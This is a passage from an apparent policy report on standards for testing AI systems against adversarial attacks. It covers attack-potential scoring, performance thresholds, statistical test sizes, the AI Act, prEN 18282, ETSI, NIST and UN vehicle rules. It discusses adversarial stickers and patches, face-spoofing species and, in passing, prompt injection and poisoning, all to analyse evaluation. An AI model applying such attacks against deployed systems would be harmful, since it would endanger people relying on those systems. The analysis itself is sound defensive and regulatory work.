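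The standard is still at an early stage. ISO/IEC registered the project in September 2025, and it was a working draft in March 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026). At its Nuremberg meeting that month, the committee asked its experts for more attack scenarios by 15 May and set a 31 July deadline for comments on an updated draft, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026).

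The project editor was due to report progress at a certification conference on 1 October. The abstract, ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), says the editors are still developing attack scenarios and that a later project might try the scores on a model product. It also mentions language models and agents, although the project's stated scope is image recognition. Unlike prEN 18282, ISO/IEC 25959 is not a candidate to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

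### Scoring a patch at the checkout

Until the adapted table exists, an evaluator has to use the general one in ISO/IEC 18045, the ISO version of the Common Criteria methodology. The points below come from its 2022 edition, which ISO/IEC's *Requirements and methodology for IT security evaluation* (2026) has since replaced. A laboratory rating a real product would use the values in the 2026 edition.

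| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for several kinds of expert |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical |
| Window of opportunity | 0 if unlimited, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult |
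| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialised, 7 if bespoke, 9 for several kinds of bespoke equipment |

An attack that scores 0 to 9 needs only "Basic" attack potential. A score of 10 to 13 is "Enhanced-Basic", 14 to 19 is "Moderate", 20 to 24 is "High", and 25 or more is beyond "High".

Suppose a shopper wants the checkout to charge €2 for a €40 bottle of wine. The shopper photographs some bottles, uses publicly available models to design a patch, prints it and tries a few versions in the shop. All the ratings in the next table are assumptions. The left and middle columns describe the same attack, but in the middle one the evaluator thinks it takes an expert.

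| Factor | Patch designed by the shopper | Same attack, stricter view of expertise | Patch copied from the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
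| Total | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Attack potential needed | Basic | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |

A checkout that the patch fools fails at every level of assurance if the score is 8, but if the score is 11 it can still pass at the lowest levels, which cover only Basic attackers. The two scores differ only in whether the evaluator calls the shopper "proficient" or "expert", and the general table gives no guidance on which word suits someone who can run published attack code. This lack of guidance supports the proposers' complaint about the table better than their count of papers does.

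The window of opportunity raises a similar problem. A query attack that needed 1,000 scans at ten seconds each would take less than three hours, so it would count as easy access if rated by duration alone. But shop staff would probably stop a customer who scanned the same bottle 1,000 times. A table that counted queries could reflect that difficulty.

The right-hand column shows how quickly a score can go out of date. Once somebody publishes a working patch, an attack that took a month takes an afternoon, although nothing in the checkout has changed. Common Criteria has a rule for a related case, in which evaluators assess a product built from components that have already passed. They need not reinvestigate vulnerabilities that were public when the components passed, unless exploiting them has become significantly easier. That exception could apply often in deep learning, where the proposers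 count close to a thousand new attack papers a year.

### What the scenarios leave out

Testers can report how many of the listed combinations they have tested, but not what share of the attacker's options those represent. A patch of 20 by 20 black or white squares has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 10¹²⁰. JRC describes the situations on the road as uncountable even when nobody interferes. Testers can find more failures than random sampling would by varying the scenarios that came closest to causing one, but the share of failed runs then no longer estimates how often the product fails across the whole range of scenarios.

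Simulation makes large numbers of runs affordable but introduces a new source of error. The simulated camera may not reproduce the glare on a printed patch, and a simulated inbox may hold six tidy messages where a real one holds thousands. Testers can repeat some simulated failures on a track to see whether they are real. They also need to repeat some simulated successes, because confirming 45 of 50 failures on the track shows that most of those failures were real but gives no information about failures the simulator missed.

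More runs or a better simulator won't reveal an attack that nobody has thought of. Someone who wrote scenarios for a sign reader in 2018 would probably have included stickers, but perhaps not infrared light. Starting from the objective, as Allahbakhsh and colleagues do, makes such gaps less likely. Under Common Criteria, evaluators can also add unplanned tests when something unexpected turns up, as long as they record them. A laboratory could reserve a fixed share of its time for this kind of open search, which would also make it harder for a manufacturer to fit a product to scenarios it knows in advance. But clean results from different teams' searches would be hard to compare.

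## How a performance-based security requirement works

A performance-based requirement starts with a decision about how much failure is acceptable. Until someone makes that decision, no system can pass any of the tests in the previous section.

A performance-based security requirement has five parts. The outcome is the event that matters, such as a car stopping at a stop sign. The measure expresses the outcome as a number, such as the share of approaches on which the car stops, and the threshold is the value that number has to reach. Verification is the procedure for checking whether the product reaches the threshold. Freedom of means lets the carmaker choose how to reach it, for example by retraining its model, adding a second camera or storing the position of every stop sign on a map.

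| Part | Clause A | Clause B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The system recognises a sign with a listed sticker | The car stops at a sign altered by the described attacker |
| Measure | Share of 240 presentations | Share of approaches |
| Threshold | At least 95% | At least 99% |
| Verification | Repeat the listed presentations | Tests that the manufacturer chooses and justifies |
| Freedom of means | Free design, fixed tests | Free design, free choice of tests |

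Neither clause dictates a design. This affects how one reads the laws that favour performance standards, because those laws mostly contrast performance with design.

### The preference in law

Article 2.8 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member states to write technical regulations, wherever appropriate, "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics". A rule that dictates a design can shut out a foreign product that works equally well in a different way. The 1979 trade code (reproduced by Lexaris) predates the WTO and used nearly the same words for both technical regulations and standards. The current agreement defines technical regulations as mandatory, so Article 2.8 doesn't directly govern voluntary standards, but an annex contains a parallel rule for the bodies that write them.

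The US Office of Management and Budget's *Revised Circular A-119* (2016) tells federal agencies to prefer performance standards "where feasible and appropriate". It defines a performance standard as one that states the required results but not the methods for achieving them. A prescriptive standard may specify materials or how to build the item. Many standards mix the two, and agencies should then choose the standard that leaves the most flexibility.

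The older definition, in OMB's *Circular No. A-119 Revised* (1998), required results "with criteria for verifying compliance". The 2016 definition omits those words, but the US Defense Department's standardisation office (DSPO) includes them in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Performance Specifications*. Clause B would arguably fail the 1998 definition, because it contains no criteria for judging the manufacturer's tests. Clause A would come closer to meeting that definition. Verification still matters under the 2016 circular, because OMB (2016) tells agencies to consider whether they could enforce a standard. OMB also warns that a standard's wording can be too detailed or not detailed enough.

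*Title 49* of the US Code defines a motor vehicle safety standard as "a minimum standard for motor vehicle or motor vehicle equipment performance". Under § 30111, each standard must also be practicable, meet the need for safety and "be stated in objective terms". The 99% figure in clause B is objective enough, but whether a carmaker searched hard enough for harmful stickers is largely a matter of judgement.

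These texts give a committee good grounds for rejecting a clause that requires a second camera, but much weaker grounds for rejecting a list of attack tests, because requiring a car to be tested against four stickers doesn't dictate how to build it. The 1998 circular even directed agencies to use voluntary consensus standards for test methods and sampling procedures when checking whether a product met a regulatory limit.

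### When regulators can rely on outcomes

In 2003, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued that a regulator can prescribe a technology when firms are much alike and one solution suits them all. When firms differ but the regulator can readily measure the result, a performance standard lets each firm find its own solution. When firms differ and the result is hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer suggested requiring firms to plan for and manage the risk. Coglianese's 2025 article with Crum favours this last approach, called management regulation, for AI.

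Suppose one carmaker can meet clause B by retraining its model for €1 million, and another by adding a map for €300,000. A rule that required retraining would make the second company spend more for the same result. It would also need amending whenever somebody invented a better defence. But a performance standard requires each company to work out its own solution, which can be hard for a small firm without specialists.

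The argument holds only if the outcome is measurable and the regulator can check it at a reasonable cost. Factory smoke meets both conditions fairly well, because an inspector can put an instrument in the chimney. Resistance to attack is harder to measure, since it depends on what attackers will try. Counting incidents doesn't help much, because there appears to be no documented malicious attack of this kind on a road vehicle. The regulator therefore has to use the results of staged attacks as a substitute.

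A company may improve the test result without improving the product, as Volkswagen did with software that recognised emissions tests. In other cases, builders may work to a broad goal that nobody checks properly, as happened with New Zealand's leaky buildings.

### From a few test conditions to a range

Vehicle regulation has moved part of the way from clause A towards clause B. Under the conventional rules described earlier, a car has to pass only under the few conditions in the test procedure. For example, if a rule tested emergency braking at 20, 40 and 60 km/h, a car that braked at all three speeds would comply even if it failed to brake at 50 km/h.

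Newer rules, such as the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, cover a whole range of operating conditions and do not prescribe test cases. Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025) add that when authorities retest production cars, their methods may differ considerably from those used for the original approval. A carmaker that tuned its brakes for only three speeds could therefore fail a later test at another speed.

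The 2022 regulation also provides for in-service monitoring, which uses data from cars on the road to assess whether the automated system is still safe. This monitoring partly meets Coglianese's condition that the regulator can check the outcome. It should work better for ordinary failures than for attacks, because the car's records may show that it missed a sign but not that somebody had put a sticker on the sign.

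Authorities need test equipment even when a requirement is broad. They can measure a car's position to within a centimetre and use robot platforms to move standard dummies of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. This equipment makes tests easy to repeat, but Fernández Llorca and colleagues also want evidence that the dummies and situations represent real traffic. They warn that without this evidence, excellent results under artificial conditions may bring little progress on the road. Euro NCAP, an independent programme that rates new cars, announces its procedures in advance, so manufacturers can design for the expected tests. An open-ended requirement discourages this only if authorities vary their tests.

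### Counting ordinary failures

Clause B allows the car to miss 1% of signs. Suppose for now that nobody interferes with the signs. By the formula given earlier for the number of test runs, the tester needs 299 independent approaches without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the car's failure rate is below 1%. At five minutes each, they take about 25 hours. For a threshold of 0.1%, the tester would need 2,995 approaches without a miss.

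This test rejects many cars that meet the requirement. A car that misses 0.5% of signs is well within the limit but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 approaches without a miss. The tester can allow three misses and keep the same 95% confidence by running 773 approaches, which take about 64 hours. That raises this car's chance of passing to about 46%. A car that misses only 0.1% of signs passes the shorter test 74% of the time and the longer one 99% of the time. A carmaker that wants to pass reliably must build a car much better than the clause requires, or pay for more testing.

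The calculation also assumes that the test approaches resemble real ones. Suppose 90% of real approaches happen by day, when the car misses 0.1% of signs, and 10% at night, when it misses 10%. Its overall failure rate is 1.09%, so it doesn't comply. If the tester tests the car only by day, it still has a 74% chance of passing. Drawing the test approaches from records of ordinary driving would correct this error.

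### Attackers choose the worst case

Records of ordinary driving don't show which sticker an attacker will use. Suppose there are 1,000 possible patterns, and ten of them always hide the sign from the car while the rest have no effect. A tester who picks a pattern at random for each approach will measure a failure rate of about 1%. But an attacker who finds one of the ten can put it on any number of signs, and the car will miss them all.

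Finding one doesn't take long. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, after 100 tries and about 95% after 300. At five minutes a try, 100 tries take about 8 hours and 300 take 25 hours, well within the month that the attacker has in clause B.

The requirement therefore has to apply to the best attack available within the attacker's means. If A(b) is the set of attacks an attacker with budget b can find, and S is the range of ordinary driving conditions, clause B amounts to

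$$\max_{a\in A(b)}\;\Pr_{s\sim S}\big[\text{the car fails to stop}\mid a,s\big]\le 0.01$$

The attacker chooses the attack a and may also control some of the conditions s, which otherwise depend on traffic and weather. For example, someone who can choose which sign to attack may pick one behind a bend and alter it at dusk. The drafters therefore have to decide which conditions the attacker controls, and the tester should look for the worst case of those conditions too.

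Random testing can still give a guarantee against an attacker who also tries patterns at random, but it takes a great many trials. Suppose the drafters want an attacker with k tries to have at most a 5% chance of finding a harmful pattern. If each try succeeds with probability p, this requires (1 − p)ᵏ ≥ 0.95. To show with 95% confidence that p is that low, the tester needs n tries without a success, where (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 at the highest permitted p. Taking logarithms gives

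$$\frac{n}{k}=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4$$

The tester has to make about 58 times as many tries as the attacker. If the attacker gets 100 tries, the tester needs 5,841 tries without a success, which takes about 487 hours of driving. An attacker who spends eight hours a day for 30 days gets 2,880 tries, so the tester would need about 168,000.

A capable attacker would also learn from each try, as in the query attacks described earlier. The tester should therefore search for harmful patterns in the same way instead of drawing patterns at random. But the calculation above does not apply to a search, because each try depends on the ones before it. A failed search leaves the same uncertainty as a measurement of robust accuracy, because a better search might find a harmful pattern.

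### Putting the attacker's budget in the threshold

Clause B limits the attacker's time and money, but two laboratories could reasonably disagree about how many attempts an attacker could make with one month and €5,000. The drafters can remove that disagreement by stating the number of attempts and separating the search for an attack from the measurement of its effect. The following clause is also an illustration, not text from a real standard.

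> Illustration C. An attack team may make up to 1,000 attempts on one car of the same model, without access to its software, and shall then choose one pattern that leaves the sign legible to a human driver. Tests on new approaches to the sign, in the conditions listed in the annex, shall show with 95% confidence that the car stops at least 99% of the time. The manufacturer shall demonstrate this for five independent teams.

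The new approaches matter because some patterns do well in a search by luck. Suppose a team tries 200 patterns five times each, and every pattern really hides the sign on 10% of approaches. By chance, about 16 patterns would work at least twice, and one or two of those would work at least three times, giving them an apparent success rate of 60% or higher. Retesting the chosen pattern on approaches not used in the search removes this bias.

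Each team needs about 83 hours for the search and another 25 for 299 new approaches, so using five teams takes about 540 hours in total, which is expensive but possible. Even if all five fail, this is weak evidence about attackers in general. If the teams were a random sample of attackers with this budget, five failures would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 45% of such attackers would succeed. To bring that figure below 5%, 59 teams would all have to fail.

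Software is easier to test. An automated attack on an e-mail assistant could make 1,000 attempts in each of 59 separate searches, and at 30 seconds an attempt, one computer would finish in about 20 days. But the results would show only how well that program does, and would be poor evidence of how well a person who tried something different would do.

A standard can also express the budget as attack potential, which accounts for expertise and equipment too but is open to the scoring disputes described earlier. Either way, the teams should be free to start from published attacks, because an attacker can copy a known pattern in a single attempt.

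### Statistical measures for neural networks

A standard can also prescribe how to measure resistance and leave the threshold to somebody else. ISO/IEC's draft standard 24029-3, on statistical methods for testing neural networks, largely does this. The December 2025 text includes three measures that an organisation can compare with a threshold:

- the drop in performance between ordinary and altered conditions
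- the share of test cases that the network fails, for example after a program swaps neighbouring letters in a sentence
- the estimated probability that the network violates a stated property, such as giving the same answer for all small changes to an image.

For the third measure, testers can use simulation methods designed to find rare failures. These methods can search widely and produce examples of failure, but unlike a mathematical proof, they can't guarantee that no failures exist.

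The organisation must set the threshold before the test and justify it by the task, the circumstances of use and existing good practice. The draft gives no universal number. *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* (Hallensleben, 2025) describes an industry initiative to develop quality measures for particular uses, including measures of security, to help decide when an AI system is "good enough" to go into service. Hallensleben chairs the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act, but the initiative comes from his employer, Resaro.

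A sensible requirement would set a minimum accuracy as well as a maximum drop, because a system with a small drop can still perform poorly. If the maximum drop were three percentage points, a sign reader whose accuracy falls from 98% to 93% in fog would fail, while one that falls from 60% to 58% would pass despite missing far more signs.

The draft requires test data that represents the conditions of use. Testers must examine each disturbance separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. Once the network is operating, somebody must regularly collect new data and check it against the same thresholds. These rules suit fog, background noise and worn sensors, which vary independently of the network's weaknesses.

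The clause on measuring adversarial robustness is much shorter. It suggests computing the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change to the input, using methods including the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The choice of method can determine whether a system passes. With a maximum misclassification rate of 5%, the hardened digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues would pass under the fast gradient sign method but fail under projected gradient descent. Drafters who want comparable results therefore have to specify the attack as well as the threshold.

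### Error rates for fake fingerprints and faces

Testers of fingerprint and face recognition already report a separate error rate for each type of attack. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks, in which somebody presents something such as a silicone finger or a printed photograph to the sensor. Fakes that people make by the same method belong to one "species". For each species s, the tester calculates the attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER:

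$$\mathrm{APCER}_s=\frac{\text{number of fakes of species } s \text{ classified as genuine}}{\text{number of fakes of species } s \text{ presented}}$$

The tester also reports the share of genuine presentations that the system wrongly classifies as attacks, because a system that rejected everybody would otherwise look perfect.

The next table shows invented results for a face-recognition system.

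| Species | Presentations | Classified as genuine | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Video on a screen | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Silicone mask | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All combined | 1,200 | 18 | 1.5% |

The combined rate of 1.5% is low mainly because the laboratory tested so many photographs. An attacker with a mask has about a 30% chance on each attempt, and the laboratory could lower the combined rate further by presenting another thousand photographs. Calculating a separate rate for each species prevents this, and the standard uses the rate of the most successful species for a given attack potential. The 30% is uncertain, since 15 successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 45%.

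ISO/IEC 30107-3 leaves the pass mark to certification schemes or customers. They can require, for instance, that no type of fake fool the system in more than 5% of attempts, while the developer remains free to detect fakes by texture, depth or movement. A committee could treat stop-sign recognition similarly, with separate failure rates for stickers, projected light and other kinds of attack, and a limit on the highest rate.

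The measure still depends on a list of attacks, because a laboratory can report an error rate only for species it has tested. The standard doesn't cover attacks that feed a fabricated video directly into the software, because they present nothing to the camera. Quality also varies within a species. The error rate for masks is an average over the masks the laboratory made, so it may be too low for a better mask that an attacker spent a month making.

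## What current rules and draft standards require

Like the management-process standards described earlier, most of the main rules on AI security require a company to work out which attacks matter, choose defences and keep records. None of them lists attacks as precisely as clause A or sets a failure rate as clause B does. The rules differ mainly in legal force and in how much they leave the company to decide.

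### The duty in the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act binds providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or sell one under their own name. The system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout its life. The Act uses "robustness" for resistance to errors and faults, such as those caused by a dirty lens. Article 15(5) covers deliberate attacks and requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance".

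This is a performance requirement without a number. Clause B would be much like it if the 99%, the month and the €5,000 were removed. The list of attack types described earlier applies only "where appropriate" and contains no scenarios. Article 9 partly makes up for the missing number by requiring tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the provider defines them. Suppose two companies sell camera systems that pick banned fans out of a football crowd. One might accept missing 1% of banned fans in disguise and the other 20%, and Article 15 has no figure to settle which is appropriate.

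The duty does not apply yet. Article 15 is in Chapter III, section 2, of the Act. Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, employment and border management. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as toys and medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations*.

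Late standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that changed the dates, lists them among the causes of a heavier compliance burden than legislators had expected. The Commission had proposed to tie the starting date to when the standards were ready, but the final text has fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 15 will therefore take effect even if no standard on attacks is ready. Systems already in service by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), although how this applies to public authorities is less clear. A company that starts selling its stadium cameras in November 2027 could avoid Article 15 for years by making no significant design changes.

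The first harmonised standard under the Act covers quality management, not resistance to attacks. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026, the Commission cited one standard, EN 18286. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management systems. A provider that follows EN 18286 in full must still prove separately that its cameras resist attack.

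The missing standard also affects who checks the product. For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses conformity itself. For biometric systems such as the stadium cameras, Article 43 allows this only if the provider has applied harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise an independent "notified body" must assess the system. A provider can also obtain a presumption of conformity through an EU cybersecurity certificate, for the parts of Article 15 that the certificate covers. This is one way the attack scores of ISO/IEC 25959 could eventually matter under the Act.

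### From threats to tests in prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC drafted prEN 18282 to support Article 15(5). Only its table of contents, introduction and definitions are free to read. The German edition of the full draft costs at least €149.80.

Following the headings in order, the provider describes the circumstances of use, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, determines which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests them and documents the result. For the stadium cameras, the circumstances might include floodlights and crowded gates. The vulnerability might be a model that responds to certain printed patterns, and the threat might be a banned fan wearing a patterned scarf. The company could retrain the model, or have stewards check anyone whose face the camera can't read, and then send volunteers through the gate in similar scarves to test the measure.

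The provider's decision about which risks are relevant could matter a great deal. CEN-CENELEC defines cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of a loss and the probability of the incident. Nobody has reliable figures for how often people try to fool cameras with printed patterns, so one company may rate the scarf as a serious risk and another as negligible. If the second company then excludes the scarf, it has no measure to select and probably nothing to test.

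The chapter on testing has separate headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and the exploitation of models or algorithms. Another heading covers "composite and red-team testing", which might catch the combined attacks that separate tests miss. The part on adversarial testing has headings for general requirements, identifying relevant attacks, designing and running tests, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge.

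The heading "Identification of relevant adversarial attacks" suggests that somebody, presumably the provider, chooses the attacks for each product rather than taking them from a list. The page numbers also suggest this. The last three headings on adversarial testing and the next clause, on confidentiality tests, all begin on the same page, which leaves little room for scenarios as detailed as clause A's. An annex gives examples of threats, but it is informative, meaning it contains no requirements.

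The rule on what an attacker is assumed to know could change test results considerably. For instance, the hardened network of Mądry and colleagues was almost twice as accurate against attacks developed on an ordinary substitute network as against attacks that used its own parameters. A provider would therefore get better results by assuming that the attacker has no access to the parameters.

The draft's scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its goal. However, the heading "Acceptance criteria" shares a page with four others, so a table of pass marks for different products would probably not fit there. The criteria could be numbers, rules for setting numbers, or checks that the provider has followed a procedure. A laboratory could apply fixed numbers without consulting the provider, but the other two would leave much of the decision to the provider.

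The introduction's third principle also lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it can justify them in the technical documentation. For instance, if the company with the stadium cameras bought its model from a supplier that keeps the parameters secret, it couldn't retrain the model against attacks, but it might add a second check at the gate and explain why. Without such a rule, the standard could exclude small companies and any kind of system that has no established defence. But the rule makes conformity depend partly on how persuasive the explanation is, which assessors may judge differently.

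Under a fourth principle, the draft gives no guarantee against all possible attacks and aims at mitigation "in line with the state of the art". A defence that is adequate in 2027 could therefore become inadequate by 2029 with no change to the standard. In this respect, the draft is closer to clause B than to clause A. prEN 18282 appears to prescribe the kinds of attack that a provider must consider and the order of the work, but not the specific scenarios.

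### After the public enquiry

The enquiry ended in mid-July 2026, on the 14th in Lithuania and the 15th in Germany. CEN-CENELEC does not appear to have published the result or the comments. The Lithuanian project page for the draft showed no comments, but that count dates from the middle of the enquiry. *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, a page from the British standards body BSI, also showed none, though it may count only comments on the original proposal. Neither count is good evidence that nobody objected. In October, European Parliament Research still described every requested standard except EN 18286 as under development.

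Objections may not change the first edition. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up the AI standards. If the enquiry is positive, they skip the formal vote that normally follows and leave the comments for the next version, which the committee starts preparing immediately after publication. If they use this procedure for prEN 18282, a company that objected to the words "small perturbation" in June could find them unchanged in the published standard.

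In June, the catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC draft, prEN 18282, gave 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date. The presumption of conformity would start only once the Commission had cited the standard. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates EN 18286's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its start as a harmonised standard to 14 October, about three months later. If prEN 18282 took as long, it would become a harmonised standard in April 2027. Providers would then have between seven and eight months to use it before Article 15 applies to Annex III systems, which leaves little time for a dispute over the tests.

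The citation may also cover only part of the standard. Each harmonised standard has an annex that maps legal requirements to its clauses, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The annex in prEN 18282 covers the AI Act, and a provider would need to check there whether the clauses on adversarial testing count towards Article 15.

Outsiders have had trouble following this process. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness about prEN 18282 would let people outside the committee see whether its testing clauses contain pass marks, and who sets them.

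### ETSI's baseline and its catalogue of attacks

ETSI published a separate standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes it as a set of minimum security measures for AI systems at every stage from design to retirement. The standard addresses threats including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. It is voluntary and is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

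EN 304 223 builds on a voluntary UK code of practice. The code requires developers to test models and systems before release and recommends independent testers, but it doesn't list attacks or set a pass mark, so a company could satisfy the testing provision with a weak test. techUK reports that ETSI is working on a companion specification for conformity assessment, TS 104 216. Until that specification is ready, two assessors may ask for quite different evidence that a company meets the same baseline.

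ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) is much more specific about attacks. It describes twelve techniques for testers with full knowledge of a model, including the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the Carlini and Wagner attack. It describes seven more for testers who can only query the model. None of its headings covers prompt injection. Because it is a technical report, it doesn't require companies to use any of these techniques.

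The report also deals with when to stop testing. One measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's internal units that at least one test input has activated. It is similar to the share of a program's lines that software tests have run. High coverage shows that the tests exercised much of the network, but a tester could activate every unit without finding the sticker that hides a stop sign from the network.

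A more direct measure is the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the network's scores can change as its input changes. Suppose "stop sign" scores 2 points higher than the next class, and a change of size 1 in the input can shift that lead by at most 50. No change smaller than 2 ÷ 50 = 0.04 can reverse the answer. The constant is hard to calculate for large networks, and one method in the report estimates it statistically. An estimate that is too low would overstate how large a change the network is guaranteed to withstand.

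Testers also need a way to tell whether an answer is right when they have no label, which software engineers call the oracle problem. ETSI suggests comparing the outputs of several models, or checking relations that should hold, such as a slightly brighter photograph getting the same answer. Adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others, so comparing outputs can fail against an attacker. If three sign readers all misread a sign as a speed limit, the tester sees agreement and may record a pass.

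The report covers only the machine-learning component, so its methods can't show how a whole car would react. It leaves the component's integration with other parts to further tests.

### International and American guidance

ISO/IEC 27090 will give guidance on security threats to AI systems and possible responses to them. Because it is guidance, it sets no requirements for companies to meet. CEN-CENELEC adapted its definition of data poisoning from ISO/IEC 27090, and in May 2026 still cited that document as a draft international standard, the stage at which national bodies vote and comment.

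The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing more generally. Part 2, published in 2025 as a technical specification, explains how established software-testing standards apply to AI, and Part 7 is to cover red teaming. Such documents can help different laboratories plan and report their work in the same way, but they don't specify how many successful attacks are acceptable.

In the United States, NIST's taxonomy defines terms for testers to use but sets no tests that systems must pass. In December 2025, NIST issued a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes, such as knowing which vulnerabilities a system has, and lets each organisation choose its own targets. Both the taxonomy and the profile are voluntary.

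NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which federal agencies must use. In August 2025, it proposed versions for generative models, predictive models and AI agents. The existing catalogue has a control for penetration testing, with blanks where the agency fills in which systems to test and how often. This is a third way to write a clause, besides A and B. The standard requires a test, and the user decides almost everything about its content.

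### Rules for vehicles

These rules and draft standards mostly do not cover the stop-sign reader. The AI Act relies on each sector's own law to introduce AI requirements for motor vehicles, aircraft and trains, as Mondaq explains. UN Regulation 155, which entered into force in 2021, is the main instrument covering attacks on cars. It binds manufacturers in the countries that apply it, and the EU has required compliance for all new cars, vans, buses and trucks since July 2024.

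An annex to Regulation 155 lists threats and matching countermeasures, and the manufacturer must consider every listed threat "as well as any other relevant risk". If a listed countermeasure is irrelevant or insufficient for the risk, the manufacturer must use another appropriate one. Before approval, the manufacturer must carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, then tests a sample of those measures, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high.

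The threats on the list are mostly conventional ones, such as false messages and tampered software. One entry covers using a magnet to disturb a gearbox sensor, but none covers an altered road sign. The regulation also defines cybersecurity as protection against threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a sign doesn't touch any component of the car. A manufacturer could therefore argue that stickers are outside the regulation's scope. An authority could reply that a sign the car can't read is a relevant risk, and it would have the better case if the sticker exploited a known weakness in the camera's software. But the authority chooses its sample based on the manufacturer's own risk ratings, so it may never examine a risk that the manufacturer rated as low.

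UN vehicle-safety experts also drafted a regulation on automated driving systems. They approved the text in January 2026 and sent it to the responsible UN forum for a vote that June. The draft relies on a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management, examine the argument and check it with tests on tracks and roads. Much like clause B, the draft lets the manufacturer choose how to meet the requirement, although "unreasonable risk" is much vaguer than "99% of approaches". Cybersecurity remains largely under Regulation 155. Neither text appears to require a test with an altered sign, so whether anybody runs one depends on the manufacturer's analysis and on what the authority chooses to examine.

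### Who decides what

Under most of these instruments, the company chooses which attacks to test, and few outsiders help set the pass mark. The entries for prEN 18282 are based on its headings and introduction.

| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | Who picks the attacks | Who sets the pass mark | Who runs the test | How often it is revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider, within named classes | Provider, who must justify it as appropriate | Provider, with a notified body for some systems | When legislators amend the Act |
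| prEN 18282 | Draft, voluntary | Probably the provider | Unclear | Probably the provider | Next version may begin right after publication |
| EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | Developer or operator | Developer or operator | Developer and operator, preferably with independent testers | No fixed interval |
| TR 104 066 | Published report, no requirements | Tester, from a catalogue | Tester | Tester | No fixed interval |
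| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance, at draft stage in May 2026 | Organisation using it | Nobody | Organisation using it | Review at least every five years once published |
| ISO/IEC 42119 | Part 2 published, voluntary | Tester | Organisation using it | Tester | Part 2 due for review after three years |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft of December 2025, voluntary | Organisation using it | Organisation using it | Organisation using it | No fixed interval |
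| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where countries apply it | Manufacturer, starting from a list | Manufacturer, subject to the authority's approval | Manufacturer, then the authority on a sample | By amendment, with management certificates renewed at least every three years |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Draft sent for a vote in June 2026 | Manufacturer, with further tests by the authority | Authority, by judging the safety case | Manufacturer and authority | By amendment, once in force |

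## Whether standards should prescribe attack scenarios

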